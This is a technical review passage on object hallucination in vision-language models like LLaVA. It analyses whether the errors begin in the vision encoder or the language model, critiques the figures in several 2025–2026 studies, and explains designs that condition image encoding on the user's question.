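LLaVA's remaining shortfall of about 26 points could come from learned associations, from objects that look alike, or from both. Two comparisons could help separate these explanations, but HalluScope includes neither. One is to test an image-only classifier, which helped separate them in Lotfinia and colleagues' study of X-rays. If a classifier without a language model also reported caps where there were only helmets, resemblance would account for some of the errors. The other is to remove the cap from a photograph that has one and leave everything else in place.

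## Does the error begin in the vision encoder or in the language model?

A model that reports a cap on a batter in a helmet could have gone wrong in two places. The encoder may have turned the helmet into vectors much like those of a cap, which leaves the language model with poor evidence. Or the vectors may have been good enough, and the language model answered "yes" anyway because caps go with bats. (The connector could lose the difference too, but none of the studies below tests it by itself.)

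The case for query-conditioned encoding depends on how often the encoder is at fault.

Many errors may require both weak visual evidence and a strong language prior. Suppose a model weighs evidence as in the dining-table example, its prior favours "yes" by 3 to 1, and the visual evidence favours "no" by 2 to 1. The combined odds favour "yes" by 3 to 2, so the model wrongly answers "yes". Visual evidence of 4 to 1 for "no" would have prevented the error, and so would a prior of 1.5 to 1 for "yes". Such an error has no single origin, and experiments can show at most how many errors each change would prevent.

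Two papers from 2026 nevertheless trace the error to different parts of the model. Both base their diagnosis on LLaVA-1.5, so their conclusions may not hold for today's best models.

### The case for the language model

Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, attribute the error to the language model, so they propose a decoding rule that subtracts the text-only prediction. They first checked whether LLaVA's vision encoder could detect the objects that LLaVA got wrong. That encoder comes from CLIP, which also has a text encoder. LLaVA doesn't use the text encoder, but the two together can score how well an image matches a phrase. Ren and colleagues took the questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly in the random version of POPE, turned each into a phrase of the form "A photo of a dog", and used the matching score to decide whether the object was present.

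CLIP alone reached 83.01% accuracy, 83.71% precision and 98.33% recall on these questions, all of which LLaVA had answered incorrectly. Ren and colleagues conclude that the encoder can detect the objects and that the error arises after the encoder.

The three scores are enough to work out which errors LLaVA had made. Let $m$ be the share that were misses, where the object was present. Recall of 98.33% means that CLIP failed to detect $0.0167m$. Precision of 83.71% means that each correct "present" came with 0.1629/0.8371 = 0.1946 wrong ones. CLIP's errors must add up to 16.99% of the questions, so

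$$0.0167\,m + 0.1946 \times 0.9833\,m = 0.1699, \qquad m \approx 0.82 .$$

For every 1,000 errors by LLaVA, CLIP's results were roughly these:

| | CLIP: "present" | CLIP: "absent" |
|---|---|---|
| Object present, LLaVA missed it (817) | 803 | 14 |
| Object absent, LLaVA reported it (183) | 156 | 27 |

About 82% of the errors were therefore misses, close to the share in Leng and colleagues' results on the same version of POPE.

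Always answering "present", without any image, would score about 82% on this set, so CLIP's 83.01% is barely better. CLIP also answered "present" for 156 of the 183 absent objects, or 85%. If present and absent objects counted equally, its accuracy would be about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. The 183 false alarms are the errors that best fit a language-prior explanation, but CLIP by itself made the same mistake on most of them.

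This doesn't prove that the encoder is at fault either. A lower cut-off makes more objects count as present, whether or not they are in the image, and the cut-off here was evidently low. The matching score is also computed from one summary vector for the whole image, whereas LLaVA receives 576 patch vectors, which may contain detail that the summary lacks. A better test would be to train a simple classifier on the patch vectors and measure how well it separates present from absent objects at every cut-off, both for questions that LLaVA answered correctly and for those it got wrong.

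Ren and colleagues' second finding concerns LLaVA's predictions with and without the image. They measured the gap between the two with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)} ,$$

which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Here $p$ is the prediction with the image and $q$ the prediction of LLaVA's language model from the text alone. The average divergence was 1.20 when LLaVA answered correctly and 0.46 when it answered wrongly. Two related measures also fell by half or more. Ren and colleagues take this to mean that the language prior dominates the wrong answers. They illustrate it with a picture of Snow White and six dwarfs, for which the larger LLaVA-1.5 gives the number as "seven" whether or not it receives the picture.

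The Snow White picture is a convincing example, but the averages would look much the same if the encoder had supplied weak evidence. Suppose an object is present and the text alone gives "no" a probability of 60%. In a sharp photograph, the visual evidence favours "yes" by 20 to 1, so the probability of "yes" rises to 93% and the divergence is 0.63. In a murky photograph, the evidence favours "yes" by only 1.2 to 1, so the probability of "yes" rises only to 44%, the model answers "no", and the divergence is 0.004. The wrong answer has the smaller divergence, even though the prior was the same and the model combined it with the evidence correctly in both cases.

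Sampling could add to the effect. Ren and colleagues' main POPE results use sampled answers, which are most likely to be wrong when the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are nearly even. If the text-only probabilities are also nearly even, the two predictions will be close only because the model was unsure.

An average divergence doesn't show whether the wrong answers were the ones the text-only prediction favoured. Chen and colleagues checked this with their strange images, and it would help to know it here too.

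The best evidence that the error begins in the language model comes from HalluScope, where LLaVA often said an object was absent when asked directly but accepted that it was present when the question presupposed it. LLaVA's encoder is query-independent, so it produced the same visual tokens for both questions. The difference in answers must therefore have arisen after the encoder.

### The case for the encoder

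Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Priors*, accept that language priors cause errors but think researchers have neglected a second cause. They expect errors in short answers to depend more on the visual features, because a one-word answer, unlike a long description, contains almost no text that can mislead the model. They call these errors visual-origin hallucinations.

Xu and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 ten yes/no questions about each image in a set from COCO. They labelled an image "hallucinated" if LLaVA got any of the ten wrong and "correct" otherwise, and drew 500 images from each group. They computed the cosine similarity between the model's embedding (its summary vector) of each image and its embedding of the correct caption. This measure is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity averaged 0.158 for the correct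 images and −0.122 for the hallucinated ones.

The gap is large but only loosely connected to the errors. The similarity concerns the whole caption, not the object that LLaVA got wrong. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly would make at least one error in 65% of ten-question sets if its errors were independent, so many "hallucinated" images probably had nine correct answers. A cluttered kitchen is also harder for a model to answer questions about and harder to summarize in one caption, so clutter could lower the similarity and raise the number of errors without either causing the other.

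Xu and colleagues also made heat maps of the image regions that most affected the answer. When the object was present, the maps for wrong answers were more spread out than those for correct ones, with 5.1% higher entropy (a measure of spread). When the object was absent, the maps for wrong answers were more concentrated, with 6.2% lower entropy, which is consistent with the model mistaking something else in the picture for the object, such as a helmet for a cap. But the method works backwards from the answer to the image features through the language model, so the language model also affects which regions are highlighted.

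Their interventions are more direct. Xu and colleagues changed the image or the encoder and measured LLaVA's average accuracy over the three versions of POPE:

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.2% |
| Random noise added to the image | 73.9% |
| Image reduced to 112 by 112 pixels | 75.1% |
| Weaker encoder (CLIP ViT-B/16) | 82.2% |
| Stronger encoder (SigLIP-SO400M) | 86.4% |

Xu and colleagues call this causal evidence, and it does show that worse visual input causes more errors. But the same would be true of any model that uses its images. Even a model with excellent vision and a strong language prior would do worse on blurred photographs, because its prior would have more influence, as it did with Leng and colleagues' black banana. The first two interventions therefore do little to explain why LLaVA makes errors on clean images.

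Swapping the encoder is a better test because the images stay clean. The stronger encoder cut the error rate from 15.8% to 13.6%, removing about one error in seven. But the three encoders produce vectors of different lengths, so at least the connector must have changed too. Xu and colleagues don't describe how they retrained it or say whether they retrained the language model.

Xu and colleagues' last piece of evidence is that tiny changes to an image can flip LLaVA's answer. They searched for such changes in 100 small steps, each in the direction that most favoured the wrong answer, and changed no pixel's colour values by more than about 6% of their range. They infer that LLaVA's visual features lie close to the boundary between a correct answer and a hallucination.

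But each step in the search for an adversarial perturbation runs through the whole model, so the search will exploit a weakness in the language model as readily as one in the encoder. Such perturbations are also a poor guide to errors on unaltered images, because they fool even ordinary image classifiers that are highly accurate on natural photographs.

Xu and colleagues did check where the perturbations acted. Over 500 flipped images, the visual tokens changed by 5.7% on average and the language model's vectors for the text by 2.6%. They take the larger figure as a sign that the effect is mainly visual. A change to the pixels can only enter through the visual tokens, however, so a change there was certain. One could just as well say that a 2.6% change inside the language model was enough to reverse its answer. (The training method that Xu and colleagues build on these images doesn't settle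 the matter either, because it updates the encoder, the connector and the language model together.)

The two papers are also hard to compare because they diagnose different errors. On the random version of POPE, Xu and colleagues' unmodified LLaVA-1.5 had a precision of 86.7% and a recall of 91.0%, which means about 209 false alarms and 135 misses. Ren and colleagues' LLaVA-1.5 had 93 false alarms and 408 misses. If both teams used the released 7-billion-parameter model, the encoder's output was the same, so the different balance of false alarms and misses must come from something later, such as the prompt or the decoding rule.

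### Object size and choice of encoder

Small objects are an obvious test for failures of vision. In *Watch Closely*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2025) shrank a car across three versions of a picture while keeping a person the same size. They gave the model the opening "In this picture," and recorded the logits for the next word. The logit for "car" fell almost in proportion to the car's area, while the logit for "person" hardly changed.

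Ma and colleagues attribute this to the encoder's low sensitivity to small objects. But the logits come from the language model, and people describing a picture have less reason to start with a distant car than with a near one. The encoder could therefore make the distant car recognisable, and the language model could still predict a different next word.

They then replaced the opening with "On the road,". The logit for the smallest car rose markedly, and it also rose when they used a blank image. In this one example, less visual evidence lowered the logit and more suggestive text raised it, as the odds calculation above would predict. The example also illustrates that the prior has more influence when the object is small.

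Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models*, varied the encoder more widely than Xu and colleagues. They used the LLaVA-1.5 recipe to train models with six different encoders and the same language model, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The last two columns here are calculated from their precision and recall, given that half of POPE's questions are about objects that are in the image.

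| Encoder | Speciality | POPE accuracy | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Matching images with captions | 87.7% | 18.9% | 5.7% |
| DINOv2 | Fine visual detail | 87.7% | 17.4% | 7.3% |
| EVA-02 | General features | 87.0% | 14.0% | 12.1% |
| ConvNeXt | General features | 86.6% | 18.1% | 8.7% |
| SAM | Outlines of objects | 80.6% | 14.4% | 24.4% |
| Vary | Reading text | 74.2% | 12.6% | 39.1% |

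With the same language model, the share of absent objects reported as present ranged from about 6% to 39% depending on the vision encoder. Vary, an encoder specialized for text, presumably supplies poor evidence about forks and chairs, and the model that received its features answered "yes" far too often. A better encoder removes most of these false alarms, though someone who saw only the answers might well attribute them to a bias toward "yes" in the language model.

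The four encoders that handle ordinary objects well are within about a point of one another in accuracy. Combining encoders helped a little more. Wang and colleagues added together the features of CLIP, ConvNeXt, EVA-02 and SAM, which raised accuracy to 89.6% and removed about 15% of the errors made with CLIP alone. Xu and colleagues removed a similar share, one in seven, with a stronger encoder. The share of genuine errors removed is probably higher, because no encoder can correct the wrong labels that Neuhaus and Hein found in POPE.

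The remaining errors did not necessarily originate in the language model. All six encoders worked on images of 336 by 336 pixels, so none could recognise an object that was too small to make out at that size.

Wang and colleagues also built a benchmark, VHBench-10, to find out which kinds of error are associated with which encoder. They took 2,000 images with detailed, accurate captions and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, insert a single error into each caption, such as a wrong colour or a wrong count. The benchmark covers ten kinds of error and has about 10,000 pairs of captions. They computed the probability that the model under test assigns to each caption, adjusted for length, without asking it to write anything. They counted an error when the false caption had the higher adjusted probability.

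Each encoder had a different pattern of errors. CLIP had the lowest error rate for the presence of objects (2.04%) but the highest for counting (7.25%). For colour, DINOv2 had the lowest rate (1.11%) and Vary the highest (11.50%). For text in images, Vary's rate was 8.36%, compared with 14.29% for DINOv2 and 16.17% for SAM. Wang and colleagues attribute Vary's result to its training on text, but ConvNeXt, a general-purpose encoder, had the same rate.

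These figures need some caution. CLIP's error rate was at least twice that of every other encoder for shapes, actions, hidden parts of objects and interactions between people. It seems odd that an encoder built for reading text should be so much better than CLIP at recognising actions. Wang and colleagues describe the CLIP model in this test as the original LLaVA. If they mean the released model, its language model is older than the ones they use elsewhere, and that may account for some of the difference.

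VHBench-10 also lacks a comparison without images. A caption with an inserted error may read less naturally than the original, so the language model could prefer the true caption without using the image. Repeating the test without the images would show how much of each score comes from the text. The differences between encoders are informative, but the low error rates are weak evidence of how well any of these models processes images.

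### Tracing the error through the language model

Swapping parts shows only that a part matters. To find out what happens inside the model when a particular answer goes wrong, researchers use activation patching, which means changing values in the middle of a calculation and recording the effect on the answer.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, a different group from LLaVA's makers, applied it to five models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each layer of a language model has two components, attention and a small network that then processes each position separately. Liu and colleagues ran every question three times:

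1. In the clean run, the model receives the image and the question as usual, and they store what each component produces.
2. In the corrupted run, they add so much random noise to the visual tokens that accuracy drops to about chance.
3. In the patched run, they keep the noise but replace the output of one component with its stored value from the clean run.

They measure the answer by the gap $\Delta$ between the logits of the correct and the incorrect word, and define a component's indirect effect (IE) as

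$$\text{IE} = \Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}} .$$

Suppose the gap is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. If restoring one component raises the gap to 1, that component's indirect effect is 1, a third of what the noise removed.

Liu and colleagues took questions about absent objects from the adversarial version of POPE, so their analysis covers only false alarms, where the model reports an object that isn't in the image. They compared each component's effect on questions the model answered correctly with its effect on false alarms. They called the components with a clearly larger effect on correct answers the visual grounding pathway, and those with a clearly larger effect on false alarms the hallucination pathway. All five models had both, with 11 to 29 grounding components and 6 to 30 hallucination components. The grounding components tended to be in the middle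 and later layers, and the hallucination components in early layers and near the two ends of the network.

Patching shows that a component passes on something that changes the answer. But Liu and colleagues add the noise to the visual tokens as they enter the language model, after the encoder has finished. If the encoder had already encoded a helmet as a cap, the mistake would be part of the clean run, and the language model's components would pass it on. Every component they identify is in the language model because they searched only there.

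Liu and colleagues found that restoring a grounding component usually moved the model towards the right answer in cases it had answered correctly, but towards the wrong answer in false alarms. They conclude that visual evidence is present in the false alarms, and that the grounding components have come to carry the model's non-visual bias.

Some reversal of this kind follows from how they sorted the questions. When the clean run gives the wrong answer, restoring pieces of it will tend to bring that answer back. The reversal also suggests that the image itself pushed the model towards "yes", an inference they don't draw. The clean and corrupted runs contain the same question and differ only in the visual tokens, so whatever the restored component brings back must have come from the image. If the question alone had produced the false alarm, the corrupted run would have favoured "yes" just as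 strongly. A shape in the image may have resembled the object, or a visible table may have suggested a chair. Both explanations fit the data, but only the first is a failure of the encoder.

Next, Liu and colleagues weakened the hallucination components by multiplying their outputs by 0.25 or 0.5. In LLaVA they weakened only the ten strongest of 30, because weakening all 30 lowered accuracy by 9 points. False alarms fell by 40% to 76%, and accuracy fell by at most 2 points.

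That sounds like a nearly free improvement, but accuracy should have gone up. If false alarms drop sharply and nothing else changes, the model makes fewer errors. Since half of the questions concern present objects, the miss rate is twice the overall error rate minus the false-alarm rate, which gives the third column here:

| Model | False alarms | Misses (calculated) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
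| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4% → 4.0% | 15.2% → 21.6% | 88.2% → 87.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 5.0% → 3.0% | 18.0% → 20.0% | 88.5% → 88.5% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 18.4% → 4.4% | 12.0% → 26.4% | 84.8% → 84.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 15.6% → 5.6% | 7.6% → 21.6% | 88.4% → 86.4% |
| InternVL3-14B | 15.5% → 9.0% | 8.5% → 15.4% | 88.0% → 87.8% |

In every model, misses rose by at least as much as false alarms fell. Llama-3.2, the source of the 76% figure, reported far fewer absent objects but overlooked more than twice as many present ones as before. The weakened components seem to bias the model towards "yes" in general, so weakening them trades one kind of error for the other. A simple test would be to subtract a constant from the logit for "yes" until false alarms fall by the same amount. If misses rose as much as they did when the components were weakened, the components would have no special connection with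 hallucination.

(The 76% may also include questions on which Liu and colleagues chose the settings. They describe a test set of 400 questions, separate from the 100 that they set aside for that choice. But no whole number of correct answers out of 400 gives 84.6%, whereas 423 out of 500 does.)

Liu and colleagues reject a simple yes/no bias, and some of their controls support them. Weakening the same number of randomly chosen components made false alarms slightly or considerably more common in the three models tested this way, so the choice of components matters. Switching off the grounding components reduced accuracy to 50% or 51% in all five models. This shows that the models need the grounding components to use the image, but not what the hallucination components contribute.

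They also tested the same settings on AMBER, a benchmark with questions about whether objects exist, what attributes they have and how they relate to each other. False alarms about relations fell by 36% to 47% in three of the models, and false alarms about existence fell by 10% to 42% in four. The correct answer to all these questions was "no", so a model that had just become more likely to say "no" would also improve. But three of the five models hardly improved on questions about attributes. A uniform shift towards "no" should have helped there too, so the components probably have a slightly more specific effect.

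### When the model settles on a word

POPE's yes/no questions don't cover most of what these models write. In *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation*, Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2026) studied full descriptions and asked at which layer the model arrives at each word.

Their tool is the logit lens. Normally only the last layer's vector passes through the step that produces logits. The logit lens applies that step to the vectors of earlier layers as well, which gives a provisional prediction $p_\ell$ after each layer $\ell$. Fazli and colleagues take the $K$ most probable tokens in the final prediction, call this set $S_K$, and compute how much probability the provisional prediction already gives them:

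$$M_K(\ell) = \sum_{w \in S_K} p_\ell(w) .$$

With $K = 40$, a value of 0.7 at layer 22 would mean that the model had already put 70% of its probability on the 40 tokens that end up ranked highest. A value of 0.2 would mean that 80% of its probability was still on other tokens.

They ran this on descriptions of images from AMBER, a benchmark whose makers listed the real objects and likely hallucinations for each image. InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and its successor LLaVA-NeXT settled on words for real objects earlier than on words for hallucinated ones. The words for real objects had higher values, most clearly between about layers 20 and 30.

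This correlation could have several causes. Fazli and colleagues note that hallucinations often come late in a description, when the model has already mentioned the obvious objects and has more text to continue from. Hallucinated objects may also have rarer names. Comparing true and false object names that are equally common and appear at the same position would remove both differences. The logit lens also assumes that the model's final step can decode an earlier layer's vectors. A low value may therefore mean that the layer stores its prediction in another form, rather than that the model lacks a clear prediction.

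Even if the difference is real, it doesn't show whether the error begins in the encoder or the language model. Several words could remain in competition until the last layers because the encoder's features are weak, or because clear features conflict with a strong prior. The result counts somewhat against the simplest version of the language-prior explanation, in which a word wins because the preceding text makes it nearly inevitable. Such words should settle early, as function words like "the" and "of" did in earlier research on language models. The hallucinated objects look more like late guesses. To investigate what causes the delay, one could enlarge or blur a single object in the image and check whether its name settles at a different layer.

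## Where can the question enter the encoding of the image?

If an error begins in the vision encoder, giving the encoder the question might prevent it. The question can enter in the pixels themselves, inside the encoder, in the connector or in the language model, and the earlier it enters, the more it can change. Han, Lu and colleagues point out in *AdaLoop* (2026) that in most models it still enters at the last of these stages, the language model.

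### In the language model

LLaVA's connector multiplies every patch vector by the same matrices whatever the user asks, so the question and the image are first combined in the language model. The connector also receives the output of only one late layer of the encoder. In *TGIF*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) see this as a weakness, because earlier layers hold spatial detail that may be lost by the late one.

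BLIP-2, another model from 2023, has a more elaborate connector called the Q-Former. Dai, Li and colleagues (2023), in *InstructBLIP*, describe how it works. The Q-Former contains $K$ vectors $e_1, \dots, e_K$ that training sets once and that then stay the same for every image and every question. (They go by the name of "learned queries", but they have nothing to do with the user's query.) Each one collects information from the patches by attention. In a simplified, single-layer form,

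$$b_k = \sum_i a_{k,i}\, v_i, \qquad a_{k,i} = \frac{e^{s(e_k, v_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(e_k, v_j)}},$$

where $v_i$ is the encoder's output for patch $i$ and $s$ is a learned score. The language model receives the $K$ results instead of the patch vectors. There are fewer of them than there are patches, so some detail has to go, and the same detail goes whether the user asks how many people are in the street or what is written on the sign.

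### Changing the order of the prompt

Within the language model, the question can affect the visual tokens only if it comes before the image in the prompt, because the causal mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones. Putting the question first requires no new module or training, so it is the easiest way to make a model's internal representation of the image depend on the question.

Two groups tested it in July 2026, and in both studies it usually made the answers worse. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the same images and questions in both orders. Its main measure on the NaturalBench benchmark is group accuracy, which counts a group of related image-question pairs as correct only if the model gets every pair right.

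| Model | NaturalBench, question first | NaturalBench, image first | Points lost on POPE with question first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.0% | 35.1% | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.2% | 27.7% | 5.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 27.6% | 35.5% | 5.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.0% | 12.3% | 37.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.2% | 22.6% | 0.5 |

In *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, Gupta and Gandelsman (2026) found gaps of 6 to 26 points across three models and three other benchmarks. The largest gap was for InternVL2-8B on MMStar, a multiple-choice benchmark, where accuracy fell from 61.6% to 35.5%.

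The question changed the visual tokens. Abhinandan and colleagues compared the tokens' final states in Qwen3-VL with the states produced by the image alone. The average cosine similarity was 0.91 with the image first and 0.86 with the question first. The image-first similarity is below 1 because a fixed system prompt precedes the image in both orders, so much of the change comes from text unrelated to the question. Some patches changed much more, with a similarity of 0.62.

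Putting the question before the image could hurt because the question's tokens then come too early to draw on the image. When the image comes first, relevant information can pass from the visual tokens to the question's tokens, and from there to the answer. The attention-cutting experiments on LLaVA traced this route. When the question comes first, the relevant information has to be collected in the visual tokens instead, and the answer has to draw on the right ones among hundreds.

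Abhinandan and colleagues cut attention links on 250 yes/no pairs and confirmed that information reaches the answer by a different route when the order of image and question changes. With the image first, cutting the link from the question to the answer position lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, and cutting the link from the image had no effect. With the question first, cutting the question's link had almost no effect, and cutting the image's link lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. But accuracy before any cut was nearly the same in the two orders, 58.8% and 57.6%. The cuts therefore show that the model computes its answer differently in the two orders, but not that this difference explains the large gaps on the full benchmarks.

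Unfamiliarity with question-first prompts is another likely cause. Most developers recommend putting the image first, and presumably train their models mainly that way. With the question first, LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to every question on all three of Abhinandan and colleagues' benchmarks, which suggests it can't handle the format at all. Qwen3-VL's results on NaturalBench also fit this explanation. When the prompt contained both the image and the question twice, the model scored 37.4% with each image before its question and 35.4% with each image after it. We can therefore learn little from these experiments about what a model could gain if its developers trained it to work with the question first.

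Gupta and Gandelsman trained their models for only a few steps on each test question, using the model's own image-first prediction as the target. This raised InternVL2's question-first score on MMStar from 35.5% to 61.5%, but only brought it about level with the image-first score, which was already 61.6%. Image-first scores rose by at most 1.2 points in any of their tests.

A fairer test of the altered visual tokens is to put the question both before and after the image. The visual tokens are then the same as in the question-first prompt, but the answer position also has a copy of the question next to it. If the altered tokens are better, this prompt should beat the ordinary image-first one. For Qwen3-VL, it made no difference on NaturalBench (35.0% against 35.1%) and was slightly worse on POPE (88.4% against 89.1%). It was clearly better on Winoground (37.5% against 31.8%), which tests whether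 a model can match images with captions that use the same words in different arrangements. Gemma also improved on Winoground and did slightly worse on POPE. Putting the question before the image may therefore help with relations between objects, but these results show no sign that it helps a model tell whether an object is present.

*Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (Pei, Huang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the text after the image but changes the causal mask so that visual tokens can attend to that text. Without retraining the model, this raised LLaVA's score from 32.0 to 38.5 on TextVQA, a benchmark of questions about text in images, and from 22.5 to 23.0 on the similar OCR-VQA. The TextVQA baseline is weak, since Lin and colleagues report 58.2 for LLaVA-1.5, so the larger gain may not carry over to a setup in which the model already reads better.

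### What a later module cannot recover

All of these changes take place after the encoder has finished, and that puts a limit on them. Suppose two photographs of a street are identical except for the sign, which reads HOTEL in one and MOTEL in the other. Suppose also that the encoder loses the first letter and produces the same vectors for both, so that $V(I_1) = V(I_2)$. Any later module computes some function $f$ of these vectors and the question, and therefore

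$$f(V(I_1), Q) = f(V(I_2), Q)$$

for every question $Q$. If the user asks what is written on the sign, the model has the same basis for its answer in both cases. However clever $f$ is, it can't be reliably right about both photographs.

The general form of this argument is the data-processing inequality. Write $\text{MI}(A; X \mid Q)$ for the mutual information between the correct answer $A$ and some data $X$ once the question is known. It measures, in bits, how much $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $A$. Then

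$$\text{MI}\big(A;\, f(V(I), Q) \mid Q\big) \;\le\; \text{MI}\big(A;\, V(I) \mid Q\big) \;\le\; \text{MI}\big(A;\, I \mid Q\big).$$

If HOTEL and MOTEL are equally likely, the photograph contains one bit of information about the answer and $V(I)$ contains none, so nothing computed from $V(I)$ and the question can contain any. Only the second of these limits applies to query-conditioned features $V(I \mid Q)$, because the encoder has access to the pixels when it computes them.

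Conditioning inside the encoder can therefore add information only when $V(I)$ has dropped something needed to answer the question, such as the lettering on a sign.

In practice, two photographs almost never produce exactly the same vectors, and a trace of the letter might survive in a form that the language model can't use. Such a trace still counts as information under the inequality, however hard it is to extract. A conditioned encoder might then help by making the detail easier to use, even though it adds no missing information.

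### In the connector

Dai and colleagues built InstructBLIP by giving BLIP-2's Q-Former the question. It works in four steps:

1. The words of the question enter the Q-Former together with the $K$ learned vectors.
2. In the self-attention layers, the learned vectors draw on the words, so that $e_k$ becomes $e_k(Q)$.
3. The altered vectors collect information from the patches, with weights $a_{k,i}(Q)$ that now depend on the question.
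4. The $K$ results go to the language model, which also receives the question as text.

Suppose one of the learned vectors gives a patch showing a person a score of 2 and a patch showing the sign a score of 0. If these were the only patches, the person's patch would get 88% of the weight. A question about the sign could reverse the scores and give the sign's patch 88%.

Conditioning the connector on the question can prevent one kind of loss. BLIP-2 has to compress the image into $K$ vectors without the question, and may lose the sign. InstructBLIP can use the same $K$ vectors for details relevant to the question. But both models keep the encoder frozen, meaning that training leaves its weights unchanged, and the encoder never receives the question. Ganz and colleagues object that InstructBLIP's Q-Former cannot compensate for anything missing from the encoder's output. A conditioned connector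 would also prevent less loss in LLaVA, which passes all 576 patch vectors to the language model.

Other adapters work at the same point. EMMA (Efficient Multi-Modal Adaptation), a small module from 2024, combines the encoder's finished output with an encoding of the instruction. *Latent Visual Contrastive Reasoning with Multi-Branch Exploration* (2026) makes the score depend on the question by replacing $s(e_k, v_i)$ with $s(e_k, v_i, q)$, where $q$ is a vector that represents the question. Each learned vector then yields its own weighted average of the patches, and annotations of where the evidence lies in the image help train the weights. In all these designs, the $v_i$ themselves are the same for every question.

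### Choosing among the encoder's layers

TGIF (Text-Guided Inter-layer Fusion) also leaves the encoder frozen, but it reaches further back. The encoder produces a set of patch vectors after each of its $L$ layers, and LLaVA uses only one of these sets. Lin and colleagues use all of them, in proportions that the question sets. A small network called the router turns a vector $f_{\text{text}}$, which summarises the question, into one number per layer. A softmax turns these numbers into weights, and the features $F_l$ of the layers are added up accordingly:

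$$z = \text{MLP}(f_{\text{text}}), \qquad w = \text{softmax}(z), \qquad F_{\text{fused}} = \sum_{l=1}^{L} w_l F_l .$$

Take an encoder with only three layers, and a patch whose vectors after those layers are (4, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4). For "What is written on the sign?", suppose the router gives the numbers 1, 2 and 0. The softmax turns them into weights of 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090, and the fused vector is

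$$0.245\,(4, 0) + 0.665\,(2, 2) + 0.090\,(0, 4) = (2.31,\ 1.69).$$

Suppose the numbers for "Describe the image" are 0, 1 and 2. The weights become 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, and the same patch becomes (0.85, 3.15). The language model receives the same number of visual tokens as before, but their contents differ.

TGIF uses the same weights for every patch, so it can emphasise the kind of detail that early layers hold, but it can't favour the sign's patches over the road's. The basic router also takes only the text as input, so "Is there a fork in the image?" produces the same mixture for every photograph. Lin and colleagues offer a second version that adds a summary vector of the image to the router's input, partly because many training prompts, such as "Describe the image", give little indication of what to look for.

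Without a constraint, a router of this kind tends to use only a few safe layers. Lin and colleagues discourage this with a training penalty that is lowest when the average weights are spread evenly across layers. In the examples they plot, the router gave more weight to early layers for questions about whether an object was present, and more to middle and later layers for questions about writing. Lin and colleagues suggest that early layers help the model check for an object by its outline. But the router may have learned little more than to recognise types of question, since an opening "Is there a" would be enough to set the weights.

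The information argument applies to TGIF in a weaker form. If $V(I)$ means the one late layer that LLaVA uses, TGIF can recover details that this layer has dropped. If $V(I)$ means all the layers together, TGIF is another function of $V(I)$ and $Q$. But those layers probably contain nearly everything in the resized image, because the first has barely begun to process the pixels. The sum is more likely to limit TGIF, because it blends the layers into vectors of the original length.

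### Inside the encoder

The question can also change how the encoder processes the patches. Ganz and colleagues' QA-ViT (Question Aware Vision Transformer) does this in the upper layers of a frozen encoder:

1. The language model's own text encoder, or its table of word vectors, turns the question into $K$ vectors.
2. A small trained network, separate for each of the upper layers, converts them to the length of the encoder's patch vectors. Call the result $F_Q$.
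3. The layer's attention runs over the $M$ patch vectors $F_V$ and the question vectors together, and QA-ViT keeps only the $M$ outputs that belong to patches:

$$F'_{VQ} = \text{Attention}(\text{concat}(F_V, F_Q))_{[0:M]} .$$

4. The layer's usual projection $P$ processes these outputs, and a new trained projection $P_g$ adds a correction:

$$F_{VQ} = P(F'_{VQ}) + P_g(F'_{VQ}) \cdot \tanh(\beta) .$$

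The question vectors serve as extra keys and values in attention, so each image patch can draw on them as it draws on other patches. If all scores were equal, 20 question vectors beside 576 patches would receive 20/596, or about 3%, of a patch's attention. Training can raise that share for patches that are relevant to the question.

Training adjusts $\beta$ from a starting value of zero. Since $\tanh(0) = 0$, the new projection contributes nothing at first, which Ganz and colleagues say helps keep the encoder's behaviour stable. But the gate covers only the new projection. The question vectors already take part in the frozen attention in step 3, so the output differs from the original encoder's even when $\beta$ is zero. This may be one reason why QA-ViT worked better in the upper layers than in the lower ones, since a disturbance in a lower layer passes through more of the encoder. Ganz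 and colleagues' explanation is that the lower layers extract basic detail that should stay as it is, while question-relevant detail gets lost higher up.

Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Visual Representations*, avoid the disturbance with a different gate. Their SteerViT is an encoder for tasks such as finding similar images, without a language model to write answers. In every other layer, a new attention step lets the patches draw on the text alone, and the result is added to the patch vectors $Z$:

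$$Z^{(\ell+1)} = Z^{(\ell)} + \tanh(\alpha_\ell) \cdot \text{CA}(Z^{(\ell)}, H_t) .$$

Here $H_t$ is the converted text, CA is the new attention step, and $\alpha_\ell$ is a gate that starts at zero. All of the text's influence passes through this gate, so the encoder is initially unchanged. After training, multiplying every $\alpha_\ell$ by 0.6, for example, weakens the text's influence without removing it.

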